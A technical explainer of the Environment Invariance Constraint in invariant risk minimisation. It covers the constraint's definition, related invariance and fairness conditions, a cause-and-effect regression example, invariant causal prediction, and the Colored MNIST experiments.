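# The Environment Invariance Constraint in invariant risk minimisation: what it requires and why it is hard to check

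## What the constraint says

The Environment Invariance Constraint applies to machine-learning models that learn from several sources of data. A model meets the constraint when the features it computes from its input have the same relation to the expected label in every source. Researchers look for such models because they hope these models will still predict well when the data change.

The usual example is a model that learns to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, the model can tell them apart by sorting green pictures from beige ones, and it will then fail on a cow on a beach. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) supposed that the photographs come from two countries, and that the cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one and 90% from the other. Grass and cows go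 together in both countries, but not equally closely, which suggests that the link may not hold elsewhere.

Each country is an environment, meaning one of several sources or conditions that yield the same kind of data. A representation Φ turns an input x into features Φ(x), and h stands for one particular value of those features. A predictor w turns h into a prediction, so the model is w(Φ(x)). The model's risk in environment e, written R^e, is its average error there, as measured by a chosen loss function. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error on the pooled data. Pooling discards the record of which country each picture came from, and that removes the evidence that grass is an unreliable cue.

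The constraint uses that record:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] \;=\; \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2] \quad \text{for every } h \text{ and all training environments } e_1, e_2.$$

The constraint requires the inputs that Φ maps to h to have the same average label in every environment. Let y be 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and suppose that in each country cows and camels are equally common and camels stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. If Φ(x) records only the background, a picture with a green background shows a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second, so Φ violates the constraint. Φ satisfies the constraint if Φ(x) records the animal's shape and an animal with a given shape is a cow equally often in both countries.

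The condition appears in the 2019 paper as a property of the representations that invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is designed to learn, but its name comes from Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*.

### One best predictor for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues began with a definition that requires a single w to be optimal in every environment, so that no other function of Φ(x) has a lower risk in any of them. For the common loss functions, this definition is equivalent to the constraint. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a short proof.

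If w may be any function at all, its value at one h places no limit on its value at another. So w is optimal in environment e exactly when, at each h that occurs there, w(h) gives the lowest average loss among the inputs that Φ maps to h. Take squared error, and write m_e(h) for the expected label E[y | Φ(x) = h, e]. For any prediction p,

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2 \mid h, e] \;=\; (p-m_e(h))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(y \mid h, e).$$

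The variance does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only at p = m_e(h), so an optimal predictor must output the expected label. The same w can be optimal in two environments only if their expected labels agree at h. If they do, setting w(h) to the common value is optimal in both.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the correct label. With labels 0 and 1 and a predicted probability p that y = 1, the average loss at h is −m log p − (1 − m) log(1 − p), where m is again m_e(h). The derivative with respect to p is zero at p = m, so the best prediction is again the expected label, and the rest of the argument still applies. But many models output an unbounded score instead of a probability, and if all the inputs at h share one label, the best score is infinite and no exact optimum exists. Kamath and colleagues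 avoid this problem by requiring only that, for any margin, however small, a single predictor comes within that margin of the optimum in every environment.

The equivalence depends on the loss. Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median, so a shared optimal predictor would mean equal medians. The equivalence also depends on w being free to take any form, which is not true of IRMv1, the practical version of IRM that replaces the constraint with a gradient penalty.

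### Where the environments overlap

The proof compares expected labels at the same h, so h has to occur in both environments. If Φ maps no input from e₂ to h, the expected label in e₂ is undefined, and w(h) can be chosen to fit e₁ alone. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore require equality only on the intersection of the supports, meaning the values of Φ(x) that occur in both environments. Tang and Liu (2024) keep this restriction in *CRIC*. Creager and colleagues omit it and write the constraint for all h, as do Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*. Taken literally, those versions equate expected labels that may be undefined, so it seems best to assume the restriction.

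With three or more environments, expected labels must be compared on the overlap between each pair. Suppose h occurs in e₁ and e₂ but never in e₃. The expected labels at h in e₁ and e₂ must still agree, because the same value w(h) has to be optimal in both. A check limited to values common to all three environments would miss a disagreement at h.

Because the constraint applies only to values of Φ(x) that occur in more than one environment, a representation can satisfy it by having no such values. Suppose the cameras in one country print the date in the corner of each picture, and Φ(x) keeps both the background and the presence of a date. No value of Φ(x) then occurs in both countries, so the representation passes, and w can apply a separate background rule to each country. Kamath and colleagues describe a similar construction by Elan Rosenfeld and others, in which the environments barely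 overlap and a representation can memorise them. Patel (2026) notes more generally, in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, that invariance has meaning only on the overlap, and that environments are most informative when they differ strongly, which is also when they are likely to overlap least.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse with it

"Invariance" has several other meanings in this literature. Each fixes a different quantity across environments.

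| Condition | What must be equal in every environment |
|---|---|
| Environment Invariance Constraint | The expected label given Φ(x) = h |
| Matched features | The distribution of Φ(x) |
| Matched features within each class | The distribution of Φ(x) given y |
| Equal risks | The average error R^e of the whole model |
| Equal label distributions | The whole distribution of y given Φ(x) = h |

Domain adaptation, the practice of fitting a model from one source for use on another, often trains Φ so that its values have the same distribution in both. Matching the distributions is neither sufficient nor necessary to meet the constraint. In the cow example, half of the pictures in each country have a green background, yet the background breaks the constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues consider two environments in which 50% and 90% of the examples belong to class 1. A feature that identified the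 class perfectly would meet the constraint, but its distribution would differ between the two. If the distributions were forced to match, the model would have to predict class 1 equally often in both environments. A model that was right about every example in the first would then predict class 1 for only half of the examples in the second, so at least 40% of its predictions there would be wrong.

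**Matching features within each class** means comparing cows with cows and camels with camels across countries. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) describes this condition as stronger than matching the features overall, but neither implies the other. For instance, the background matches overall but not among cows, because 80% of cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in the other.

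How it relates to the constraint depends on how common each class is. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(y=1 \mid h) \;=\; \frac{P(h \mid y=1)\,P(y=1)}{P(h)}.$$

If each class makes up the same share of every environment, matching within each class fixes everything on the right-hand side, so the constraint holds. If the shares differ, the constraint may not hold. For example, suppose a medical test is positive for 80% of sick people and 20% of healthy people at every hospital. A positive result then means an 80% chance of illness at a hospital where half of the patients are sick, but only about a 31% chance at one where a tenth are sick.

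The constraint can also hold without matching feature distributions within classes. Suppose a feature takes the values a and b, and in every environment y = 1 in 75% of the a cases and 25% of the b cases. If a makes up half of one environment and 80% of another, its share of the examples with y = 1 rises from 75% to 92%. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that when the input distribution changes but the labelling rule does not, matching within classes excludes every informative representation for almost any pair of input distributions, even though keeping the whole input would satisfy the constraint.

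Risk extrapolation, proposed by David Krueger and colleagues, pushes a model towards the same average error, or risk, in every environment. In the form that Tang and Liu give, it adds the variance of the risks across environments to the training objective. But equal risks are neither necessary nor sufficient for the constraint to hold. Suppose that y equals h plus noise with mean zero, and that the noise has variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, as in a regression that Arjovsky and colleagues use. The best prediction is h in both environments, so the constraint holds, but the squared-error risks are 10 and 20. Now suppose that y is h + 1 in one environment and h − 1 in the other, and that the model predicts h. Every prediction is off by exactly 1, so the risks are equal, but the constraint fails at every value of h that occurs in both environments.

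The constraint holds if the label is independent of the environment once Φ(x) is known, because a distribution determines its mean. For labels of 0 and 1 the reverse is also true, because the mean is the probability of a 1, which determines the whole distribution. The same goes for several classes if y is a list with one 0-or-1 entry per class. The reverse can fail if the classes are numbered 0, 1, 2 and the numbers are averaged, since a feature value that always means class 1 has the same average as one split evenly between classes 0 and 2. This is why *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), written by one of the inventors of IRM, can state that with cross-entropy and unrestricted classifiers the IRM condition reduces to conditional independence.

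With real-valued labels, the constraint can hold without conditional independence. In the noisy regression, the expected label is h in both environments, but the labels vary more around h in one of them. Patel therefore classes the constraint as strictly weaker than conditional independence, and Tang and Liu treat it as the minimal requirement that the stronger versions share. The constraint is deliberately weak because noise levels vary in real problems, as Arjovsky and colleagues note, and a change in them does not alter the best prediction.

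### The constant representation and the full IRM problem

A model can meet the constraint and be useless. If Φ maps every picture to the same value h, the expected label given h is the average label in the environment. So a constant representation meets the constraint if and only if the average label is the same in every environment. This holds when cows appear in half of the pictures from each country, and the best w then predicts "50% cow" for every picture. If cows appeared in 70% of the pictures from the second country and still half of those from the first, the constant representation would violate the constraint.

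A constant representation satisfies the constraint only if the average label is the same in every environment, a condition that some published statements omit. Creager and colleagues correctly say that trivial representations "may" satisfy the constraint. Tang and Liu present the constant representation as always available, and Yoshida and Slavakis describe random guessing as invariant by definition, but both claims need the condition. It applies to random guessing because a random guess carries no information about y, so the expected label given the guess is just the environment's average label. Patel proves the corresponding result for the label's whole distribution, showing that a constant representation is invariant if and only if that distribution is the same in every environment.

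Renaming the values of Φ(x) one for one doesn't affect whether the constraint is met, but discarding information by merging values can help or hurt. Merging "green" with "beige" makes the background feature meet the constraint, because the average labels of 0.8 and 0.9 both become 0.5. Merging a with b in the two-valued example above causes a representation that had met the constraint to violate it, because the average labels become 50% in one environment and 65% in the other.

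The constraint therefore needs an accuracy objective beside it, and IRM supplies one:

$$\min_{\Phi,\, w} \; \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Here w∘Φ is the model that applies Φ and then w, and w̄ ranges over all predictors that could replace w. The condition on the right is the shared-optimum form of the constraint, and it rules out the background feature. Shape and the constant representation both satisfy it, but shape has the lower sum of risks. IRM therefore has a higher training error than ERM, which would have used the information that the background carried about the training pictures. Accepting this higher error is worthwhile only if the relation between shape and label also holds in new environments, and the usual argument that it does is causal. The problem is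 also hard to solve in this form, because checking a single candidate Φ requires solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment.

### The same condition in fairness research

Algorithmic fairness researchers call the constraint group sufficiency. Demographic groups replace environments, and a score, such as a predicted chance of defaulting on a loan, replaces Φ(x). Sufficiency holds when people with the same score default at the same rate regardless of group. Creager and colleagues drew the connection and adopted the field's measure of violations, the sufficiency gap.

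Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, found that ERM is a natural way to reach sufficiency without a fairness constraint. This is compatible with IRM's starting point, that ERM breaks the invariance constraint. ERM on pooled data can satisfy the constraint when the group adds little information about the label beyond what the inputs provide. In the cow example, the country does add information, because the same green background means a cow 80% of the time in one country and 90% in the other.

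The same paper points out that a score calibrated within every group is automatically sufficient. Calibration means, for example, that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 default in each group. But a score can be calibrated and sufficient and still be nearly useless. The paper's example assigns everyone the average default rate of their own group. If these rates differ, no two groups share a score, so sufficiency holds trivially, as it did for the photographs with a date in the corner.

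## A regression with one cause and one effect

The smallest example in which the constraint separates a cause from an effect has two inputs and a label. Arjovsky and colleagues generate them in order:

$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

Each N(0, v) is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise with mean zero and variance v. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₂. The variance σ² is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The task is to predict Y with the smallest squared error.

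### Three regressions

All the variables have mean zero, so the best line for predicting Y from either input passes through the origin. Its slope is the covariance of the input with Y, divided by the variance of the input. For X₁, the covariance and the variance both equal σ², so the slope is 1 in both environments. For X₂, the covariance is the variance of Y, which is 2σ², and the variance is 2σ² + 1. The slope is therefore 20/21 in the first environment and 40/41 in the second.

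With both inputs, the regression combines two estimates of Y. X₁ misses Y by noise of variance σ², X₂ misses it by noise of variance 1, and the two errors are independent. The best prediction weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance:

$$\hat Y = \frac{1}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\,X_2.$$

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 | Squared error in the two environments |
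|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 |

Because all the noise is Gaussian, the regression predicts the expected value of Y given the inputs, so we can check whether a representation meets the constraint by comparing the regression weights across environments. The representation Φ(x) = X₁ meets it. Using Φ(x) = X₂ violates it at every value except 0, and keeping both inputs violates it wherever X₁ and X₂ differ. A constant also meets the constraint, since Y averages 0 in both environments. The feature 2X₁ − X₂ meets it too, because its covariance with Y is 2σ² − 2σ² = 0 for any σ², so the best prediction from it is 0 in both environments.

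The invariant rule has a squared error of 10 or 20, depending on the environment, while a rule that uses X₂ can get below 1. ERM therefore puts most of its weight on X₂. Equal amounts of data from the two environments, when pooled, act like a single environment with σ² = 15, and the fitted weights are 0.0625 on X₁ and 0.9375 on X₂.

### A small violation and its cost

The training errors are almost no help in detecting that X₂ is unreliable. A single slope of 0.968, fitted to X₂ on the pooled data, has a squared error only 0.005 above the best possible in the first environment and 0.0025 above it in the second. At X₂ = 4.6, one standard deviation from zero in the first environment, the expected value of Y differs by about 0.11 between the two environments, while Y has a standard deviation of at least 4.5.

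Suppose that an intervention in a later environment sets X₂ to one million, an example from Arjovsky and colleagues. X₂ then carries no information about Y. The rule with slope 0.952 predicts that Y is about 952,000, and its squared error is about 9.1 × 10¹¹. The squared error is about 9.5 × 10¹¹ for the rule with slope 0.976 and about 8.8 × 10¹¹ for the ERM rule with both inputs. The error of the X₁ rule is still the variance of the noise in Y.

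A million is an extreme value, and ERM often does better under milder changes. With σ² at 10, the ERM rule has a lower error than the X₁ rule until the variance of the noise in X₂ rises from 1 to about 11. If only σ² changes, ERM has the lower error as long as σ² is above about 0.88. At σ² = 0.1, the error is 0.88 for the ERM rule and 0.1 for the X₁ rule. So the argument for the invariant rule in this example depends mostly on how badly one expects the link from Y to X₂ to break.

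It also takes a fair amount of data to notice that the two slopes on X₂ differ. The variance of a slope estimated from n samples is roughly the squared error of the regression divided by n times the variance of the input. That gives 0.0454/n in the first environment and 0.0238/n in the second, so the estimated difference between the slopes has variance 0.0691/n. The true difference is 0.0232. For a test at the 5% level to detect it with 80% power, meaning that the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time and notices a real difference of this size 80% of the time, the difference must be 2.80 standard errors. Hence

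$$n \approx \frac{2.80^2 \times 0.0691}{0.0232^2} \approx 1{,}000 \text{ samples per environment.}$$

This calculation assumes that the relation is a straight line. Without that assumption, the test would have to compare expected labels separately at different values of X₂. With no assumptions at all, a useful test is impossible, as a later section explains. The test needs far fewer samples when the environments differ more. If σ² were 1 in the first environment instead of 10, the slopes would be 0.667 and 0.976, and about 20 samples from each environment would be enough.

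### Worst-case risk and valid interventions

Arjovsky and colleagues define robust prediction as a low worst-case risk,

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f),$$

where OOD stands for out of distribution and 𝓔_all contains every environment that could arise, observed or not. Everything then depends on what 𝓔_all contains. They specify it with a structural equation model, a list of equations like the three above, each of which produces one variable from its direct causes and some independent noise. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations, and each intervention creates an environment.

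An intervention is valid if no variable causes itself through a loop, the expected value of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given its direct causes stays within a finite range. The equations for X₁ and X₂ can otherwise change in any way. For example, either one can be replaced by a constant of one million.

Under these rules, a linear predictor that gives any weight to X₂ has unlimited worst-case risk, because an intervention can make X₂ arbitrarily large. The X₁ rule's worst-case risk is the largest noise variance allowed in Y.

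A more general argument also covers nonlinear predictors. Let f be any predictor, and suppose that for every environment e there is a second environment e′ in which the direct causes have the same distribution and Y responds to them in the same way, but the other variables add no information about Y. The best possible prediction in e′ is the expected label given the direct causes, which is what the causal rule predicts, so f has at least as much error there as the causal rule. The causal rule has the same error in e′ as in e, so the worst-case error of f across environments can't be lower than that of the causal rule.

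The argument works for any set of inputs, provided the label's distribution given those inputs never changes. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues proved such a result in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning* (2015), over essentially all distributions that preserve the label's relation to the chosen inputs. For linear models, *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018) describes the causal coefficients as those that minimise the largest squared error over a class of perturbations.

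The argument's weak point is its assumption that e′ exists. If the possible interventions are milder, another rule can have a lower worst-case error. *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020) proves that the causal rule is optimal in a linear setting when the interventions create unbounded variability in every direction of the inputs, and notes that the ordinary conditional mean can be the better choice for small classes of interventions. Suppose the noise in Y in the regression above always has variance 10 and the equation for X₂ never changes. Then the weights 0.091 and 0.909 are right in every environment and give an error of 0.91, while using X₁ alone gives an error of 10.

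In *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) study the stable blanket, a set of inputs that takes advantage of such cases. It contains the direct causes of Y, some of Y's direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. A direct effect is included if interventions do not alter it and it is not downstream of a direct effect that they do alter. If no intervention changes the equation for Y, a predictor built on the stable blanket is at least as accurate in every environment as one built on the causes alone.

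One experiment tested the idea on a physical apparatus that shines coloured light past a row of sensors. The label came from one sensor, and an opponent could choose among up to 49 environments that altered the last pair of sensors. A predictor that used every variable did worst when the opponent had many environments to choose from. A method that looked for invariant and predictive sets of variables in three training environments chose the colour of the light and the middle pair of sensors. The predictor using these variables had a lower error than the one using colour alone, and no other predictor did better once the opponent had more than a very small number of environments to choose from.

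Even the stable blanket does not always have the lowest worst-case error. In a counterexample by Kühne and colleagues, Y is a fair coin and X₁ is a copy of Y. When a switch X₂ is on, the copy is wrong with probability p < 1/2. Y influences the switch, and interventions can change how the switch works. The only invariant set is the empty one, so the invariant rule always predicts a probability of one half and has a squared error of 0.25. But under any of these interventions, the copy is wrong with probability at most p. Predicting 1 − p when X₁ = 1 and p when X₁ = 0 therefore has a squared error of at most p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for p = 0.1.

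The second condition on interventions can fail too. If the rule that links X₁ to Y changes, even a predictor based on X₁ goes wrong. *Mining Invariance from Nonlinear Multi-Environment Data* (Goddard, Du and Xiang, 2024) handles a case of this kind with 0-or-1 labels by using an effect of Y whose equation is stable. Suppose that, among otherwise similar examples, the effect averages 0 when Y = 0 and 10 when Y = 1. If it averages 7 among such examples in a new environment, then 70% of them have Y = 1. The method needs inputs from the new environment but no labels.

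Average performance may also matter more than the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analysed a similar linear setting, in which the effect is γ times Y plus noise and each environment draws its own γ at random. Predicting from the causes beats pooling on average over new environments if γ averages zero, or if γ has some other average but varies enough. All of these guarantees assume that the relation between causes and label also holds in the new environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues point out that no test on training data can confirm this.

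### Robust optimisation over the training environments

A simpler way to prepare for bad cases is to minimise the largest error among the environments already at hand, usually after subtracting a baseline r_e from each:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{tr}}} \big( R^e(f) - r_e \big).$$

The baselines stop an environment with noisy labels from dominating the result. With both baselines at zero, the environment with σ² = 20 always has the larger error, so the solution is the regression for that environment, with weights 0.048 and 0.952. If r_e is the variance of Y in each environment, the other environment has the larger error after the baselines are subtracted, and the weights are 0.091 and 0.909. No choice of baselines removes X₂ from the regression.

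Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under mild technical conditions, that any solution to this problem is also a stationary point of a weighted sum of the training errors (a point where the sum's gradient is zero). Robust optimisation is therefore like ERM on some mixture of the training environments. In this example, every such mixture acts like an environment with σ² between 10 and 20, so the weight on X₂ stays between 0.909 and 0.952 and the worst-case risk over all valid interventions remains infinite. Robust optimisation protects against mixtures of the training environments, whereas the constraint uses the difference between them as evidence about X₂. The constraint can therefore lead to a rule that still works when the equation for X₂ changes, even though that equation was the same in both training environments.

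### When invariance in training extends to all environments

IRM can check invariance only on the training environments, while the argument from worst-case risk needs it everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a theorem that connects the two for linear models. It assumes that:

- the label is a linear function of some hidden causal factors, plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those factors;
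- the d observed inputs are a linear mixture of the causal factors and other factors, which may be correlated with the causal ones and with the noise, and a linear map can recover the causal factors from the mixture;
- the representation is linear and has rank r, so that it keeps r independent directions of the input and discards d − r;
- there are more than d − r + d/r training environments, and they lie in "linear general position".

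Then a representation supports one best linear predictor in all the training environments exactly when it does so in every valid environment.

General position means that the environments differ in enough separate ways. Formally, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

$$\mathbb{E}[X^e X^{e\top}]\,x - \mathbb{E}[X^e \varepsilon^e],$$

one for each environment, must span more than d − r dimensions, where ε is the noise in the label. The proof is short. Suppose that a representation passes in every training environment but that its predictor differs from the causal one, and let x be the difference between their weights. The conditions for a least-squares optimum then force all these vectors into the directions that the representation discards. Those directions have only d − r dimensions, and general position says that the vectors span more, which is a contradiction.

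The number of environments is the main practical difficulty. With 1,000 inputs, a representation of rank 10 needs more than 1,090 environments and one of rank 100 needs more than 910. A representation that keeps more of the input needs fewer, but the requirement still grows in step with the size of the input. (Elan Rosenfeld and others later derived limits of their own, which belong with the gradient penalty.)

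Arjovsky and colleagues also show that, given enough environments, covariance matrices drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy general position with probability one. Real environments aren't random draws, however, and their own two-variable example is an exception. The feature 2X₁ − X₂ passes in every environment of this kind, because the best prediction from it is 0 whatever σ² is. But if a later environment holds X₂ at 0, the feature equals 2X₁ and the best prediction becomes half its value. So environments that differ only in σ² are never in general position, however many of them there are.

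In this case the failure is harmless, because the feature predicts nothing in training and the accuracy objective rejects it. In fact two environments are enough here, although the theorem asks for more than three. The slope of Y on a feature aX₁ + bX₂ is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(a+2b)}{\sigma^2(a^2+2ab+2b^2)+b^2},$$

which changes with σ² unless b = 0, which leaves X₁, or a = −2b, which gives the useless feature. Arjovsky and colleagues likewise found that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

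Arjovsky et al. had no theorem for nonlinear representations. They hoped to show that each new environment removes one degree of freedom from the possible solutions, but could not find a version of general position under which they could prove this.

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) filled part of the gap. The relation between causes and label may be nonlinear, and the noise may differ between environments, but the representation can only keep or drop each input. The main condition is that if including a set of inputs alongside the causes would bias a pooled regression, the expected label given that set must differ between at least two environments. Two environments can then be enough. In the regression above, X₂ alone and the pair X₁, X₂ both satisfy the condition, so the theory applies.

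Their method trains a predictor against an opponent in each environment. The opponent is trained to find patterns in the prediction errors using only the predictor's inputs. The best possible opponent measures how far the predictor is from the expected label in that environment. For a predictor that uses X₂ alone, this distance equals the excess errors found earlier, 0.005 and 0.0025. Using X₁ instead raises the squared error by about 9 and 19, so the penalty needs a weight of several thousand before the method selects X₁. The guarantee also does not help with photographs, because no subset of the pixels is "the animal's shape".

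### Invariant causal prediction

*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) had already used invariance to look for the causes of a variable. For each subset of the inputs, the method tests whether a regression of Y on that subset has the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the differences between Y and the predictions) in every environment. It then reports only the inputs that appear in every subset that passed.

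Because the method takes the intersection, its report can't contain anything outside the set of true causes if that set passes. A test at the 5% level rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, so the report is free of false causes at least 95% of the time, however many other subsets the method tests. In simulations with 100 settings and 1,000 data sets for each, the method's rate of false selections stayed within this limit, while every competing method's rate reached 40% or more in some settings. The method often reports too few causes, though. It was the best at recovering the exact set in 23 settings, while another method, LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

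Each new input doubles the number of subsets, because every existing subset can either include it or leave it out. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets and thirty have more than a billion. For a yeast data set with 6,170 genes, Peters and colleagues first narrowed the possible causes of each gene to ten and then considered subsets of at most three, which left 176 to test for each gene. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that deciding whether any non-trivial invariant solution exists across two environments is NP-hard, even for linear models, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

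The two-variable regression shows a different weakness of the method, which rejects the true cause, X₁. When the method tests X₁, the coefficient is 1 in both environments, but the residuals have variance 10 in one and 20 in the other, and the method requires their distributions to be equal. Fewer than 100 samples per environment are enough for it to reject X₁, while detecting the change in the slope on X₂ takes about 1,000.

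With a few hundred samples, the method can name the effect as the cause, which is worse than returning nothing. It rejects the empty set, because the variance of Y doubles from 20 to 40, and it rejects X₁. It usually accepts X₂, because the residual variances, 0.95 and 0.98, are too close to tell apart with so few samples. It usually accepts the set containing both inputs too. X₂ is the only input common to the accepted subsets, so the method reports X₂. The method's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes equal noise in Y across environments. With unlimited data, the method would reject every subset and report no causes.

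Comparing only the coefficients would fix this, since X₁ would pass and X₂ would fail given enough data. This amounts to requiring equal expected labels, as the Environment Invariance Constraint does. Goddard and colleagues note that stabilised regression, a later method, also relies on this weaker condition. Arjovsky and colleagues compared invariant causal prediction with IRM, in its gradient-penalty form, on a larger version of the example with ten causes and ten effects. They used three training environments and eight set-ups, some with hidden common causes and some with the inputs mixed together. IRM recovered the weights most accurately in all eight. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the inputs, so its errors were small on the effects and large on the causes.

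## Colored MNIST: the constraint computed by hand and in a trained network

Colored MNIST has the same structure as the regression above (a cause, a label and an effect of the label), but its inputs are images. Arjovsky and colleagues built it from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture goes through four steps:

1. It gets a preliminary label, which is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
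2. The preliminary label flips with probability 0.25. The result is the final label y.
3. A colour code copies y and then flips with probability p.
4. The picture turns red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Only p differs between environments. It is 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second and 0.9 in the test environment, where most pictures with label 1 are green.

Without the flips in step 2, the digit would predict the label perfectly and ERM would gain little from using colour. With the flips, perfect digit recognition predicts the label with 75% accuracy, while colour alone gives 80% in the first training environment and 90% in the second.

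### The expected label for each representation

The digit and the colour are independent once y is known, so Bayes' rule gives the expected label for any combination of the two. For a red picture of a digit from 5 to 9,

$$P(y=1 \mid \text{5–9, red}) \;=\; \frac{0.75\,(1-p)}{0.75\,(1-p)+0.25\,p}.$$

For a green picture of the same digit, p and 1 − p swap. If the two groups of digits are equally common, as they nearly are in MNIST, the expected labels are as follows.

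| What Φ(x) keeps | Value of Φ(x) | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Colour | red | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Digit | 5–9 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Digit and colour | 5–9, red | 0.923 | 0.964 | 0.25 |
| Digit and colour | 5–9, green | 0.429 | 0.25 | 0.964 |

The values for green alone and for the digits 0 to 4 follow by symmetry. For example, a green picture of a 3 has label 1 with probability 1 − 0.923 = 0.077 in the first environment.

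The constraint compares the two training columns. The constant and the digit each meet it, but colour violates it, both alone and combined with the digit.

Kamath and colleagues checked every possible representation in a simplified version with two bits of input, one for the digit group and one for the colour. A representation of two bits can only group their four combinations, which can be done in 15 ways. Three of these meet the constraint. One is constant, one records only the digit, and one records only whether the digit and the colour agree. The expected label is 0.5 whether or not they agree, so the third representation depends on colour but is as useless for prediction as the constant. The digit has the lowest error of the three, and IRM with an unrestricted predictor chooses it. Kamath and colleagues also showed that any two different values of p rule out the same representations,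 so two training environments are enough here.

The violations are easier to detect than the one in the regression. Creager and colleagues computed a sufficiency gap of 0.1 for colour, because the expected label differs by 0.1 between environments for both red and green pictures. Given both digit and colour, the expected label differs by 0.041 when they agree and by 0.179 when they disagree, or about 0.086 averaged over all pictures. If we already suspect colour, about 200 red pictures from each environment are enough to detect the difference between expected labels of 0.8 and 0.9 with 80% power at the 5% level, and each training environment has 25,000 pictures.

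### What happens when the colours reverse

A predictor that uses only the digit is right 75% of the time in all three environments, and a constant predictor is right half the time. A predictor that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in the training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

Keeping the digit as well as the colour does not improve accuracy. When the two disagree, the probabilities in the table show that the label matches the colour more often than the digit. A green 7, for example, has label 1 with probability 0.429 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The best predictor therefore makes the same decisions as one that ignores the digit, though with different confidence, and it too is right only 10% of the time in the test environment. When fitted to the pooled data, where the colour code flips 15% of the time on average,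 it gives label 1 a probability of 0.944 for a red 7 and 0.346 for a green 7. The true probabilities in the test environment are 0.25 and 0.964.

Kamath and colleagues also computed the squared errors, with labels coded as 0 and 1. In the test environment, the pooled predictor's error is 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 from predicting 0.5 every time. The digit predictor's error is 0.19.

### The results from 2019

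Arjovsky and colleagues trained small neural networks on the two training environments and averaged the results of ten runs. They also used ERM to train a network on greyscale versions of the pictures, so that the network couldn't use colour. The first two rows of the table give the accuracies computed by hand above.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only, by hand | 85% | 10% |
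| Digit only, by hand | 75% | 75% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |

No invariant model can do better than 75% on new pictures, because a quarter of the labels don't match the digit. ERM's training accuracy is above the 85% it could get from colour alone, presumably because the network memorised some of the flipped labels. Its test accuracy is above the 10% that colour alone would give, so it did not follow the colour every time.

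IRM's accuracy in the test environment is about 8 points below the ceiling. The greyscale network's is 2 points below, which roughly indicates how much accuracy is lost just from learning digits with noisy labels. IRM's accuracy also drops 4 points between training and test, while the greyscale network's drops half a point, so the IRM network probably still used colour a little.

Creager and colleagues repeated the experiment with IRM's default settings and got similar numbers, 86.3% and 13.8% for ERM and 71.1% and 65.5% for IRM. (They also ran versions with inferred environments and with other amounts of label noise, which come up with the Waterbirds data.)

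But the way the original settings were chosen favours IRM. Kamath and colleagues point out that in the 2019 experiment, the IRM network was chosen from runs with random settings for having the highest worst-case accuracy across all three environments, including the test environment, while the settings for ERM were arbitrary. When Kamath and colleagues drew random settings for both methods and trained with squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss. But when they picked the IRM network by its training objective, it did notably worse in the test environment than always answering "50%".

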